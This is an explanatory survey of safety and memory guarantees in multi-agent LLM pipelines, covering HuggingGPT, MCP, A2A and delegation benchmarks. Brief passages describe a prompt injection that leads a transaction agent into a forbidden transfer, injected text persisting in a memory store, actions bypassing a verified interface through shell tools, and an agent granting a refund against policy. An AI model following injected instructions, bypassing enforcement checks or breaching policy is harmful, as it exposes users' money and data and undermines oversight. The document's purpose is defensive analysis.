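# Safety and memory guarantees in language-model pipelines that delegate subtasks to other models and tools

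## How a model delegates work, and what counts as a guarantee

A language-model pipeline with delegation is a program in which one language model receives a request, splits it into subtasks, hands each to another model or an ordinary software tool, and combines the results into an answer. That model, together with the code around it, is the orchestrator. Each subtask it hands off is a delegated step, and a language model that carries out such a step is a sub-agent, which may call tools of its own. Businesses already run such pipelines in finance and supply chains, which makes it pressing to know whether a pipeline ever takes a forbidden action and whether each step acts on correct, current information. A pipeline can do well on either question and badly on the other.

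### One request through HuggingGPT

The pattern of delegating subtasks to other models developed in 2023, when ChatGPT could handle only text and Hugging Face, a public repository of machine-learning models, offered specialised models for images, speech and video. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) connected the two. ChatGPT acts as the orchestrator and selects which specialised model to call based on each model's written description.

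In one HuggingGPT example, a user supplies a picture of a person and asks for the person's pose, a new picture that combines this pose with a text description, and a spoken description of the image. HuggingGPT handles the request in four stages.

In the first stage, task planning, ChatGPT receives the request with an instruction, a few worked examples and a list of 24 permitted task types, and returns a plan in JSON, a plain-text data format. For this request the plan has six tasks: pose detection, image generation from pose and text, object detection, image classification, image captioning and text-to-speech. The user did not ask for object detection, classification or a caption, but these presumably supply material for the spoken description.

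Each task in a plan fills four slots. The prompt contains a worked example for a pose request, which looks like this as a table:

| `id` | `task` | `dep` | `args` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pose-detection | -1 | image: `e3.jpg` |
| 1 | pose-text-to-image | 0 | text: "a girl reading a book"; image: `<resource>-0` |

The `task` slot holds a type from the permitted list, and `id` is the task's reference number. `dep` lists the tasks that must finish first, with -1 for none. `args` holds the inputs, which come from the user or an earlier task. With tasks as nodes and dependencies as arrows, the plan forms a directed graph without cycles, called the task graph. Because the later stages require this exact format, Shen and colleagues set the model's sampling temperature to 0, which makes its output more stable, and raised the odds of the curly brackets that JSON requires.

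The second stage is model selection. Hugging Face has too many models to list in one prompt, so ordinary code drops every model of the wrong task type, ranks the rest by downloads and keeps the top few. ChatGPT then picks one from this shortlist and gives a reason. The ranking treats downloads as a proxy for quality, which Shen and colleagues defend only "to some extent".

Then the code runs the models. A task starts once everything in its `dep` slot has finished, and tasks with no dependencies run in parallel. The pose image does not exist yet when ChatGPT writes the plan, so ChatGPT uses the placeholder `<resource>-0` instead of a file name. The code replaces the placeholder with task 0's output just before task 1 starts. In the last stage, response generation, ChatGPT receives the plan, the chosen models and their raw results (for object detection, boxes with a probability for each) and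 writes the answer.

That swap is a small case of memory management, because the orchestrator has to store an output under a name and later fetch the right one. Here, as in newer systems, the model chooses the reference and code resolves it. The code is easy to get right and even to prove right, but it is harder to ensure that the model chooses the right reference. If ChatGPT had pointed task 1 at another task's image, the code would have fetched it without raising an error, the image generator would have accepted it, and the user would have received a plausible picture in the wrong pose. HuggingGPT faces an easy version of this problem because a later task uses each output within the same request, which leaves little time for anything to change.

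Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot ensure that a plan is feasible, let alone optimal. They also note that repeated calls to ChatGPT take time and that the prompt can hold only a limited number of model descriptions. The model sometimes fails to follow its instructions or returns wrong answers, which causes exceptions in the program. With GPT-3.5 as orchestrator, human raters considered 63 percent of test requests resolved. Better models make these problems rarer but do not guarantee that they won't occur.

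They also chose to produce the whole plan in one query. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two experimental agents of the same period, asked the model for one next task at a time. Shen and colleagues do not say which approach is better. Planning in one query always produces a plan, but doesn't guarantee that each step is correct. Planning step by step takes many more queries, and a single bad prediction can lead to an endless loop.

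### What later pipelines added

HuggingGPT's specialised models each did one narrow job, whereas a current sub-agent is a full language model with tools. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* documents how the main agent in the company's Agents API can create sub-agents, message them, wait for them and interrupt them. By default, up to six run at once. Each has its own context, which is the text available to the model when it produces its next output, but they all share one filesystem and inherit the main agent's tool connections and credentials. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. There a sub-agent works through search results and logs in its own context and returns only a summary, and it may start sub-agents of its own. The summary keeps the main agent's context short, but the main agent does not receive any detail that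 the sub-agent leaves out.

The task graph can now grow and change while parts of it are running. An older guide of the same title, OpenAI's *Multi-agent* for the GPT-5.6 models, lists one action that gives an existing sub-agent more work and another that interrupts a sub-agent mid-turn. OpenAI recommends a single agent where each step depends directly on the previous one, where agents would compete for the same changeable resource, or where the application needs a fixed execution graph. A fixed graph is also the easiest kind to reason about in advance, and competition over a changeable resource is an obvious way to end up with incorrect memory.

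An agent's memory can now outlast a conversation. HuggingGPT could draw on the log of the current chat. A session in Anthropic's Managed Agents service starts empty by default, but developers can attach a memory store. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* defines this as a collection of text documents that the agent reads and edits like files in a folder. Later sessions can read what earlier ones wrote, and several sessions can share a store. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process called "dreaming", which goes through past sessions and reorganises the stored memories. Developers can choose whether a human reviews the changes. So a note that an agent reads may be months old, may come from a different agent, and may have been rewritten automatically since it was written.

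Two open standards define how one model or tool hands off a task, a result or a stored plan to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, connects an AI application to servers that offer tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one independent agent delegate work to another. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) illustrates the difference with a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The manager's agent reads the restaurant's inventory system through MCP, then asks a supplier's agent for the ingredient through A2A. The two agents may discuss the order over several turns, and the supplier's agent may suggest a substitute. A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026, and according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), more than 150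 organisations back it.

A2A limits what the delegating side can guarantee because it can see little of the other agent. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the other agent's tools, memory, model and internal plan stay hidden. The client gets an Agent Card (a file that describes the agent's skills, address and login requirements), a task number, the task's current state (such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed) and the task's final output. A proof about the client's own code cannot cover what happens inside the other agent.

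In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed sessions from MCP, so each request is now self-contained. A server that needs to remember something between calls can issue a handle, a short reference that the model passes back as an argument in its next call, similar to HuggingGPT's placeholder. The model can see the handle and pass it from tool to tool, which the project found better than session state hidden in the transport layer, but the model can also pass the wrong handle.

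### Where the state lives

State is any information that affects what the pipeline does next. In a delegating pipeline it sits in four places, and they can disagree.

| Place | What it holds | How trouble starts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | Instructions, tool results and summaries in view | A value was right when it entered and the world has changed since |
| The orchestrator's record of the task graph | Which steps exist, which have finished, what each produced | The record shows an unfinished step as finished, or ties an output to the wrong step |
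| Shared memory | Files, databases and notes that more than one step or agent reads or writes | One agent overwrites another's entry, or an entry outlives the fact it records |
| The outside world | Account balances, stock levels, a customer's actual wishes | It changes without notice |

Every place except the outside world holds copies and records, which can be wrong. An entry is stale if it was correct when recorded but a later change has made it out of date. Suppose two sub-agents share a filesystem. The first reads a configuration file into its context, and a minute later the second edits the file. The first then works from a stale copy, even though the shared memory is correct.

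The orchestrator's record can also be wrong in less noticeable ways. OpenAI warns developers that a completed "create" or "wait" action does not mean that the sub-agent has finished its task. Code that ignores this warning starts the next step too early. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes one possible result, in which a reporting agent queries a database before a data agent has confirmed that the data are available, and writes its report from incomplete figures. The paper also describes a sub-agent that receives its task through A2A and then formats the parameters wrongly for an MCP tool. This error halts the run, which is better than producing an incomplete report because somebody will notice it.

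### Safety, liveness and correct memory

Allegrini and colleagues use an automated financial planner as their running example. A user asks it to draw up a budget and invest $1,000. A data agent gathers market data, a planning agent calculates the risk, and a transaction agent makes the investment.

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, for example that the transaction agent never invests before the planning agent has calculated the risk. A single finite run can refute it. If the log shows an investment at step 7 and no risk calculation in steps 1 to 6, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens, for example that every request eventually gets a response. No finite log can refute this, because the response might still arrive after the log ends.

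Under the standard definitions in computer science, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. Adding a 60-second deadline to "a response eventually arrives" turns it from a liveness property into a safety property, because once 60 seconds pass without a response, no continuation can satisfy it.

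Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a planner that refuses every request never makes a forbidden trade. A useful measure is therefore the safe success rate, the share of tasks that a pipeline completes correctly without violating the safety property at any step.

Now suppose the planner may buy only funds on an approved list and may spend at most $1,000. Its memory store records that the user tolerates high risk, but the user told the bank last week that this had changed, and nobody updated the store. The planner buys $1,000 of a volatile fund from the approved list. It broke no rule, so the pipeline is safe, but the outdated memory left the user with the wrong investment.

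A pipeline can have correct memory and still be unsafe. The same planner could have current records of the profile, prices and balance when a malicious outside agent sends it a message with a hidden instruction to transfer the money to a different account, an attack known as prompt injection. If the transaction agent complies, it makes a forbidden transfer even though every fact the planner used was correct.

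"No step ever acts on a stale value" is formally a safety property too, since one finite run can refute it. The practical difference is what a checker must know. Code can stop the transfer by comparing the account number in the proposed action with a list of permitted accounts, but to catch the outdated risk profile, it would need to know what the user told the bank last week.

Each kind of failure can also cause the other. A check that blocks payments to suppliers whose contracts have ended depends on a list of contracts, and if the list is out of date, the check lets a forbidden payment through. Conversely, Anthropic warns that a successful prompt injection can write malicious text into a memory store, where later sessions read it as trusted memory.

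### How strong a guarantee is, and what it rests on

A guarantee is a claim about all runs, or a bounded share of runs, that follows from stated assumptions. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) distinguish empirical, distributional and universal guarantees, and rank them by the set of situations each covers. For example, each kind would cover a different set of situations in which the planner never sends money to an account outside the permitted list.

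An empirical guarantee covers only the cases tested. If a team sends the planner 500 requests, some of them hostile, and sees no forbidden transfer, it has, strictly speaking, shown only that those 500 requests did not cause one.

A distributional guarantee covers a stated distribution of inputs. If the 500 requests were independent random draws from such a distribution, the same result of no failures supports a larger claim: with 95 percent confidence, the planner fails on fewer than about 0.6 percent of requests from that distribution. This claim depends on the assumption about how the requests were drawn, which no longer holds when an attacker chooses them.

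A universal guarantee covers every possible model output. For example, if code between the model and the bank checks each account number against the list and blocks payments to any other account, whether payments go only to listed accounts no longer depends on the model. Moon and Varshney prove a universal guarantee for rules about the actions of PocketFlow, a minimalist agent framework. Their machine-checked proof assumes that the model can produce any action.

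Moon and Varshney present the three strengths of guarantee as nested sets, each contained in the next. The nesting holds only when the guarantees concern the same property, and in practice they seldom do. A universal guarantee is possible for properties that code can decide from the action, its arguments and the recorded state. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness outside that scope, so a claim that a sub-agent's summary is honest has to rest on weaker evidence. Memory correctness is only partly within it. Code can ensure, for every model output, that an update to a shared file goes through only if the file is unchanged since the agent read it, but it can't ensure that a stored risk profile matches what the user wants today.

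Even a universal guarantee has a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply to the deployed system. Moon and Varshney's contains the policy, the definitions that link the abstract model to the real program, the proof checker, the compiler, and a small piece of code that feeds in the language model's actions. The main attraction of their approach is that the trusted base excludes the language model, its training and its prompts.

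The most fragile assumption is that every effect on the outside world passes through the interface that the proof covers. OpenAI's sub-agents, for instance, can use the command-line tools of their shared environment. If one of those tools can reach the bank directly, a payment can bypass the interface, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't cover flaws in the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney cite a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel that had lain dormant for nearly a decade, and they recommend a conventional sandbox underneath for that reason. A sandbox can't correct errors in the policy, however. The proof establishes that the code enforces the list of permitted accounts, but if a supplier changed banks last month and the old account is still on the list, a payment to it passes every check.

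## How planning and delegation are measured

Some benchmarks of planning and delegation compare the orchestrator's plan with a reference plan before anything runs. Others record which model received a subtask, and still others check the files and database records the pipeline left behind, without evaluating the plan. A pipeline can score well on one kind of benchmark and badly on another.

### Comparing a plan with a reference plan

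To score plans automatically, a benchmark needs requests whose correct plans are known. Writing these by hand is slow, so Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), the group that had built HuggingGPT, created *TaskBench* by starting from plans and producing a request to fit each one.

The plans come from a tool graph, in which each node is a tool and each arrow leads from one tool to another that may follow it. TaskBench has three such graphs:

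- The first covers 23 kinds of Hugging Face model. An arrow joins two of them if the output type of one matches the input type of the other, as when speech recognition produces text and translation accepts text. This gives 225 arrows.
- The second applies the same rule to 40 multimedia tools, such as a file downloader and a video editor, and has 449 arrows.
- The third covers 40 everyday services such as shopping and web search, where only the order matters. Any service may follow any other, so the graph has all 1,560 possible arrows. These services exist only as documentation. A program can compare a plan that uses them with a reference plan, but nobody can run it.

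Code then drew small pieces from each graph: single tools, chains of tools, or branching graphs without cycles, with up to ten tools per piece. For each piece, GPT-4 wrote a user request that called for exactly those tools in that arrangement, and filled in the arguments. Shen and colleagues call this method "back-instruct". Rule-based checks, a language model's own critique and human reviewers removed almost four in ten of the samples, leaving 17,331.

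A model under test receives the request and the list of tools, and returns a plan. Most scores use F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's items that appear in the reference) with recall R (the share of the reference's items that the model returned): F1 = 2PR / (P + R). F1 runs from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply it by 100.

| Score | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Node F1 | The tools in the plan |
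| Edge F1 | The arrows between tools; an arrow counts only if both of its ends match |
| Normalised edit distance | For chains, the number of edits that would turn the plan into the reference, scaled by length; lower is better |
| Parameter-value F1 | Triples of tool, parameter name and parameter value |

Suppose a user has a recording of a German talk and wants a short spoken version in English. The reference plan is to transcribe, translate, summarise and speak. The model's plan uses the same four tools but summarises the German text and then translates the summary. Every tool matches, so node F1 is 1. The reference has the arrows transcribe→translate, translate→summarise and summarise→speak, while the model's plan has transcribe→summarise, summarise→translate and translate→speak. The plans share no arrows, so edge F1 is 0. If an edit can insert, delete or replace one tool, correcting the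 sequence takes two edits, and dividing by its length of four gives an edit distance of 0.5. Parameter-value F1 would detect a different error, such as setting the translator's target language to French.

The user might be happy with the swapped plan, which also produces a short English talk and leaves less text to translate. In the financial planner, swapping "calculate the risk" and "invest the money" breaks a safety rule, but edge F1 penalises both swaps in the same way.

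Shen and colleagues tested models of 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4 came out ahead. Its scores are now of historical interest:

| Tools | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Parameter-value F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 81.5 | 54.7 | 60.9 |
| Multimedia | 90.9 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Everyday services | 96.9 | 80.5 | 71.1 |

GPT-4 and every other model tested were better at picking tools than at connecting them. GPT-4's plans were also less accurate when requests needed more tools. They matched the whole reference graph for 96 percent of requests that needed one tool, 54 percent of those that needed four and 25 percent of those that needed eight, though only 60 requests needed eight.

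The reference plans also contain mistakes. Human reviewers found errors in 18 of the 148 samples they checked. One sample is a request for a summary of "a long text" that is never supplied. In another, the plan should translate news articles but passes the output of a sentiment analysis to the translator instead. A perfect planner would lose points on samples like these. GPT-4 also wrote the reference plans it was tested against, which may have inflated its scores. The metrics do rank models much as human raters do, with average rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.78 on two standard measures, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a plan is right.

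Researchers developing planning methods still use TaskBench, often with small, old models. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026), for example, runs its main experiments on CodeLlama and Vicuna, two model families from 2023. TaskBench scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. Newer models appear in benchmarks where the orchestrator delegates real work.

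### From an executable plan to a satisfied user

To evaluate HuggingGPT, Shen and colleagues had three experts rate its plans and final answers on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as orchestrator, 91 percent of plans could run and 78 percent were a reasonable response to the request, but the raters considered only 63 percent of requests resolved. With the weaker Vicuna-13B, 79 percent of plans could run but only 16 percent of requests were resolved. Checking only for error messages would therefore have badly overestimated how well that pipeline worked.

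The same work shows how much planning scores depend on who writes the reference plan. The team used GPT-4's plans as the correct answers for most of its automatic tests, but also had expert annotators write plans for 46 complex requests. Against the experts' plans, GPT-4's accuracy was 41 percent on sequences and 58 percent on branching plans. Some of the mismatches must be planning errors and others reasonable alternatives, but the accuracy figures count both as wrong.

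### Whether the right model gets the work

TaskBench evaluates only the plan. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stud ​ies what orchestrators do when they can delegate part of a task at any point. The orchestrator delegates by calling a tool, `call_model`, with another model's name, a description of the subtask and a budget. The other model sees only that description, not the earlier conversation. Each of eleven models from seven vendors served as orchestrator and could call the other ten.

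The tasks come from three existing benchmarks: GAIA (research questions with exact answers), tau-bench (customer-service conversations), and BFCL (calls to software functions over several turns). Gao and colleagues varied the information the orchestrator received about the other models. In one condition it received only their names. In three others, its prompt described their strengths, using one source each: public information such as vendors' claims, measured pass rates, or summaries by two judge models. In the last, the prompt had no descriptions, but the orchestrator could look up the measured pass rates with a tool.

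Average quality hardly changed across the five conditions, staying between 39 and 41 percent on GAIA, 67 and 70 percent on tau-bench, and 53 and 54 percent on BFCL. Routing changed much more. For each delegation, code inferred which skill the orchestrator had mostly been using and checked whether the chosen model had the best record in that skill. With names only, the orchestrators picked the best model 14.2 percent of the time. With descriptions from public sources, this fell to 7.5 percent, below the roughly 10 percent expected from choosing at random among ten models. With the look-up tool, it rose to 29.5 percent, but this was only 36 of 122 delegations.

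Better routing could not do much for quality because the orchestrators rarely delegated. With names only, they made 0.41 calls per task on GAIA and 0.17 on BFCL. On tau-bench they made 89 calls in 7,260 task runs across all conditions. Average quality was flat, but results differed between orchestrators. With the look-up tool, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 41 to 57 percent on GAIA, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 4.5 points. Each task ran once per setting, so some of this may be due to chance.

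Gao and colleagues also estimated an upper limit on the gain from delegation, assuming that the orchestrator handed each whole task to the model with the best record in the task's main skill and that this model succeeded at its usual rate. Average quality would rise from 41 to 68 percent on GAIA, from 70 to 85 on tau-bench and from 54 to 85 on BFCL. These estimates are optimistic, and nobody ran the delegations. The potential gain is also concentrated in weak orchestrators. MiniMax M2.5 could go from 17 to 80 percent on GAIA, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro already scores 93 and has almost nothing to gain. Much of the potential gain thus comes from having a strong model do a weak model's work, which a developer could also achieve by choosing a stronger orchestrator.

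### Whether delegation beats working alone

An orchestrator can choose the best available helper for a subtask that it should have done itself. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 166 workplace tasks, such as managing courses or analysing a company's data, which agents carry out through MCP tools. The researchers judged that 89 of the tasks call for sub-agents and that a single agent can handle the other 77 efficiently. For each of the 89, they wrote a reference delegation plan that lists which sub-agents to start, in what order, and the subtask for each.

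This gives two error rates. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks in which the main agent starts no sub-agent. The over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 tasks in which it starts at least one. Ding and colleagues also ran every task with the same model working alone. The last two columns below show their comparison scores as ratios, where 1 means sub-agents made no difference. The success ratio covers the tasks in which the model delegated, and the cost ratio covers only those it also solved.

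| Main agent | Missed delegation | Needless delegation | Success, relative to working alone | Cost, relative to working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 8% | 94% | 0.74 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 39% | 30% | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 9% | 65% | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 16% | 60% | 1.19 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 51% | 17% | 1.29 | 1.0 |
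| MiniMax M3 (MiniMax) | 80% | 9% | 0.75 | 1.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol started sub-agents for nearly everything, and it cost more than twice as much and solved fewer tasks than when it worked alone. Kimi K3 delegated sparingly and solved more tasks than it did alone, at about the same cost. Ding and colleagues conclude that delegation tends to help open-source models and harm closed ones. Two closed models are weak evidence for that, especially since MiniMax M3, an open model, did about as badly as GPT-5.6 Sol. All the models also ran in Kimi-Code, an agent framework from Kimi K3's developer, which may have suited Kimi K3 best.

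The overall index multiplies the benefit over working alone by the match with the reference delegation plan. Kimi K3 ranks fourth of eight on this index, although it was the only model that improved on success, speed and cost together. Its delegations matched the reference plan poorly, mainly because it made so few. Such a large disagreement between the reference plan and the outcome may mean that the plan needs correcting.

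In a further experiment, the researchers put the annotators' reference delegation plan into the prompt of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which then followed it closely. On the tasks it delegated, the model solved about as many as it did when working alone. Delegating made it somewhat faster, shortening its longest path of consecutive steps by roughly 13 percent, but more than tripled its cost.

Across all eight models, sub-agents turned failure into success in 130 cases and success into failure in 124. In more than half of those 124, a failure in a delegated step carried over into the final result. Ding and colleagues counted 625 cases in which the delegating setup did better than the single agent in some way, but in 305 of them the main agent did not delegate. They suggest that the longer delegation prompt sometimes leads to a better solo solution, though ordinary variation between runs could explain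 part of the improvement.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) requires delegation. The main agent cannot use tools or answer the task itself, and has to work through sub-agents that run on six smaller models. The benchmark has eight kinds of task, with 50 examples each. Three mainly test how the agent splits up the work (decomposition), three how it assigns the parts (delegation) and two how it combines the results (aggregation). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest on six of the eight, with an average of 50.5 out of 100. No model scored above 11 on finding the root cause of software failures or on a treasure hunt across a hidden map.

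Gao and colleagues also tested whether their sub-agents helped simply because they used more computing. They gave a single Claude Haiku 4.5 the same budget as a swarm led by Claude Haiku 4.5, and let it keep revising its answer until the budget ran out. On writing long survey articles, the single agent scored 31 and the swarm 41. The swarm also did better on understanding many documents and on wide web searches, but not on root cause analysis. These results look more favourable to delegation than those from MS-Eval, probably for two reasons. The team selected or built SwarmBench's tasks for parallel work, while nearly half of MS-Eval's tasks do not need sub-agents. The swarm could also draw on six different models, while the single agent used only one.

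### When another model does the marking

Some qualities of a plan can't be scored against an answer key. For example, two people could divide a research task differently and both do it well. Benchmarks often use a second language model to judge these qualities.

HuggingGPT's evaluation used GPT-4 to judge branching plans because several arrangements can be correct. GPT-4 received the request and the plan, and answered yes or no with a reason. It had to check whether every task was on the permitted list, whether the plan could achieve what the user wanted and whether the order made sense. It approved about half of GPT-3.5's plans, but Shen and colleagues warn that these verdicts are "not always correct". GPT-4 also had to ignore the arguments of each task, so a plan that gave the image generator the wrong picture would pass.

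SwarmBench's judge uses the log of a run to give the main agent separate marks from 0 to 100 for decomposition, delegation and aggregation. It is prompted to mark the quality of the agent's actions, regardless of whether the final answer is correct. Aggregation received the lowest marks overall, so current models seem to be better at handing out work than at putting the results together. Gao and colleagues compared the judge with a human annotator on 50 logs per task and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.79. For aggregation the correlation was about 0.73, which means the judge's marks account for roughly half of the variation in the human's marks. That is good enough for comparing averages over many runs, but the mark for a single run is weak evidence. Because there was only one annotator, it is also unclear how closely two humans would agree.

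MS-Eval relies less on a model for scoring. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labels what each sub-agent worked on, and code then matches the labels with the reference delegation plan. Ding and colleagues need these labels because setups name their sub-agents differently. A wrong label distorts the match score but doesn't affect the two delegation error rates or the cost comparison.

### End states and repeated attempts

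A benchmark can avoid both reference plans and judges by checking what the pipeline changed. In SwarmBench's Batch Download task, sub-agents search a simulated website for about eleven files per request, among drafts, mirror copies and deprecated versions with similar names. Code then checks the output folder and counts a file only if it is in the right place and its checksum, a value computed from its contents, matches the correct version. GPT-5.4 scored 88 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 34. In the treasure hunt, only chests that reach the base earn points. In both tasks, Gao and colleagues' scoring can give full marks to any division of labour that works, and an agent gains nothing by falsely reporting success.

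Tau-bench tests agents on customer service tasks. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent talks to the customer, must follow a written company policy, and uses tools that read and change the company's database. At the end, code compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. If the policy forbids a refund and the agent grants one anyway, the two states differ and the agent fails the task.

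Tau-bench also introduced a reliability measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. A task with success probability p contributes p^k to the average, so pass^k falls or stays level as k increases. The similarly named pass@k rises with k because it requires only one success among k attempts.

Two agents can both succeed in 80 percent of attempts but have very different pass^8 scores, which measure the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, averaged over tasks. If the first agent always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20, its pass^8 is 0.80. If the second has an 80 percent chance on every task, its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. Running each task once would not distinguish them, but the first agent is much easier for a company to manage because staff can learn which 20 tasks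 not to give it.

To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for each task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. With 6 successes in 8 attempts and k = 4, this gives 15/70, or about 0.21.

Repeated runs cost money, and many evaluations skip them. Gao and colleagues ran each DecisionBench task once per setting, so their data support only pass^1, the ordinary success rate. In SwarmBench, Gao and colleagues ran five tasks five times each with two orchestrators and found that average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.6 points. A steady average does not show whether the agent solves the same examples every time.

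### Which scores could support a claim about safety or memory

A plan score can help assess a safety property if the property concerns the plan. For example, "The planner always calculates the risk before it invests" requires a path in the task graph from the risk calculation to the investment, and an evaluator could count the plans that lack this path. Edge F1 is unsuitable here because it combines the one edge that matters with many that don't. Even when the plan is correct, the code might start the investment before the risk calculation finishes.

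End-state checks are better evidence, but they can miss forbidden actions that leave no trace in the final records. A sub-agent might open a customer's file without permission, or send $1,000 to the wrong account and get it back before the test ends. So to measure the safe success rate, the evaluator has to check the log of actions as well as the result. Tau-bench comes closest to a safety test because it has written policies. But Gao and colleagues saw almost no delegation on it, so their results provide very little evidence about whether delegated steps follow a policy.

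The evidence on memory is even more limited. Batch Download penalises an agent for keeping a deprecated file instead of the current one, but the simulated website does not change during the run, so nothing the agent has read can become stale. Specialised memory benchmarks, by contrast, use facts that change during the test.

Evaluators can apply pass^k to any yes-or-no outcome, including "finished the task, took no forbidden action and used no stale value". It is the easiest of the measures here to adapt to a claim about safety or memory. The result would still be empirical rather than distributional, because benchmark designers seldom draw tasks at random from the requests a pipeline will face. In TaskBench, for instance, Shen and colleagues fixed the ratio of single-tool tasks, chains and branching plans at 3:7:8, but real users may send mostly single-tool requests.

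## How an error in one step reaches later steps

The calculation behind pass^k also applies to the steps within a single run. Suppose a task has n steps that must all be right, and each is independently right with probability p. The run then succeeds with probability p^n. With p = 0.99, this is 90 percent over 10 steps, 37 percent over 100 and less than 0.01 percent over 1,000. A pipeline would have to get each step right 99.9 percent of the time to complete 100 steps with 90 percent probability.

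The formula explains why long tasks are hard, but it can be far off for a real pipeline, partly because errors are correlated. Suppose 5 percent of requests are ambiguous, and the pipeline gets a fifth of its steps wrong on those and none wrong on the rest. It gets 99 percent of steps right on average, but it completes 95 percent of its 100-step runs, while the formula predicts 37 percent. Later steps also correct some errors, and other errors don't affect the rest of the output. If the speech model in the HuggingGPT example fails, the user still gets a picture in the right pose.

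Making later steps more accurate doesn't fix a mistake in the plan. If the orchestrator misunderstands which company the user wants to analyse, the report will be useless even if every sub-agent follows its instructions perfectly.

### Errors that start with the planner

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how errors pass through a pipeline with three roles. A planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that answer and solves the problem, and a critic reviews the result and can change it. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the roles in eight combinations. All the questions were multiple choice, so code could check the answer after every stage. There were 263 questions from AGIEval (school and university exams), 127 from PythonIO (programming) and 283 from LogiQA (formal logic).

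The planner's answer was wrong this often:

| Planner | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |

Later stages corrected many of these errors. GPT-4o as planner answered about 60 percent of the AGIEval questions correctly. The final answer was correct on 77 percent when GPT-4o filled all three roles, and on 91 percent when Claude replaced it as executor and Gemini replaced it as critic. Each stage sees the original question and can answer it afresh, so cubing the planner's accuracy, which gives about 21 percent, underestimates the final accuracy. A sub-agent that receives only a description of its subtask usually can't correct earlier errors this way.

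Barrak calls a change from a wrong answer to a right one a repair, and the reverse a harm. Claude was the best executor, with a repair rate of 10 percent and a harm rate of 0.25 percent. Among critics, GPT-4o had the highest repair rate, at 5.2 percent, and Claude had the highest harm rate, at 1.9 percent. A critic is only worth having if it repairs more answers than it harms. That depends on the earlier stages, because a nearly perfect executor leaves few wrong answers to repair and many right ones that the critic could change.

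Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure, but the rule for assigning blame favours this conclusion. Barrak attributes a wrong final answer to the planner unless a later stage changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so a question that is too hard for all three models counts as a planner error. The planner in this study also proposes an answer instead of dividing up the work, so the results are better evidence about the effect of a wrong first answer than about that of a bad task graph.

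The study also compared simple pipelines, in which each stage passes on the question and a one-letter answer, with structured pipelines, which had defined roles, a checked format for each hand-off and a saved record of each stage. The largest gain was on PythonIO with Claude in all three roles, where accuracy rose from 61 to 98 percent. Barrak credits the structured hand-offs, but in the structured pipelines Claude's answers as planner were already 96 percent correct before any hand-off, compared with 54 percent when Claude worked alone. Most of the gain must therefore come from some other change, perhaps in the first prompt or in how the code read the answers. The hand-offs are a more plausible explanation for the gain on AGIEval, where accuracy with GPT-4o in all three roles rose from 57 to 77 percent, mostly after the planner's stage.

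Structure slightly reduced accuracy in 5 of the 24 comparisons. The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models, and the best of them scored only slightly higher than Gemini alone on AGIEval (93.5 against 92.4 percent) and LogiQA (85.2 against 84.5 percent), and tied with it on PythonIO.

### Finding the step that decided a failure

Barrak could locate errors by comparing each stage's answer with the answer key. In most pipelines the intermediate steps have no answer key, so when the final result is wrong, the developer has only a long log to work from. Failure attribution is the search for the agent and step responsible for the failure.

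Researchers define the deciding step of a failed run in two ways. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. The older benchmark Who&When uses the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Suppose a search agent invents a fact at step 4, and a verifier fails to catch it at step 6. Who&When's definition selects step 4, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues' definition selects step 6, because the run was still recoverable until then. A developer might want to fix both the search agent and the verifier, but an attribution method gets credit for identifying only one of them.

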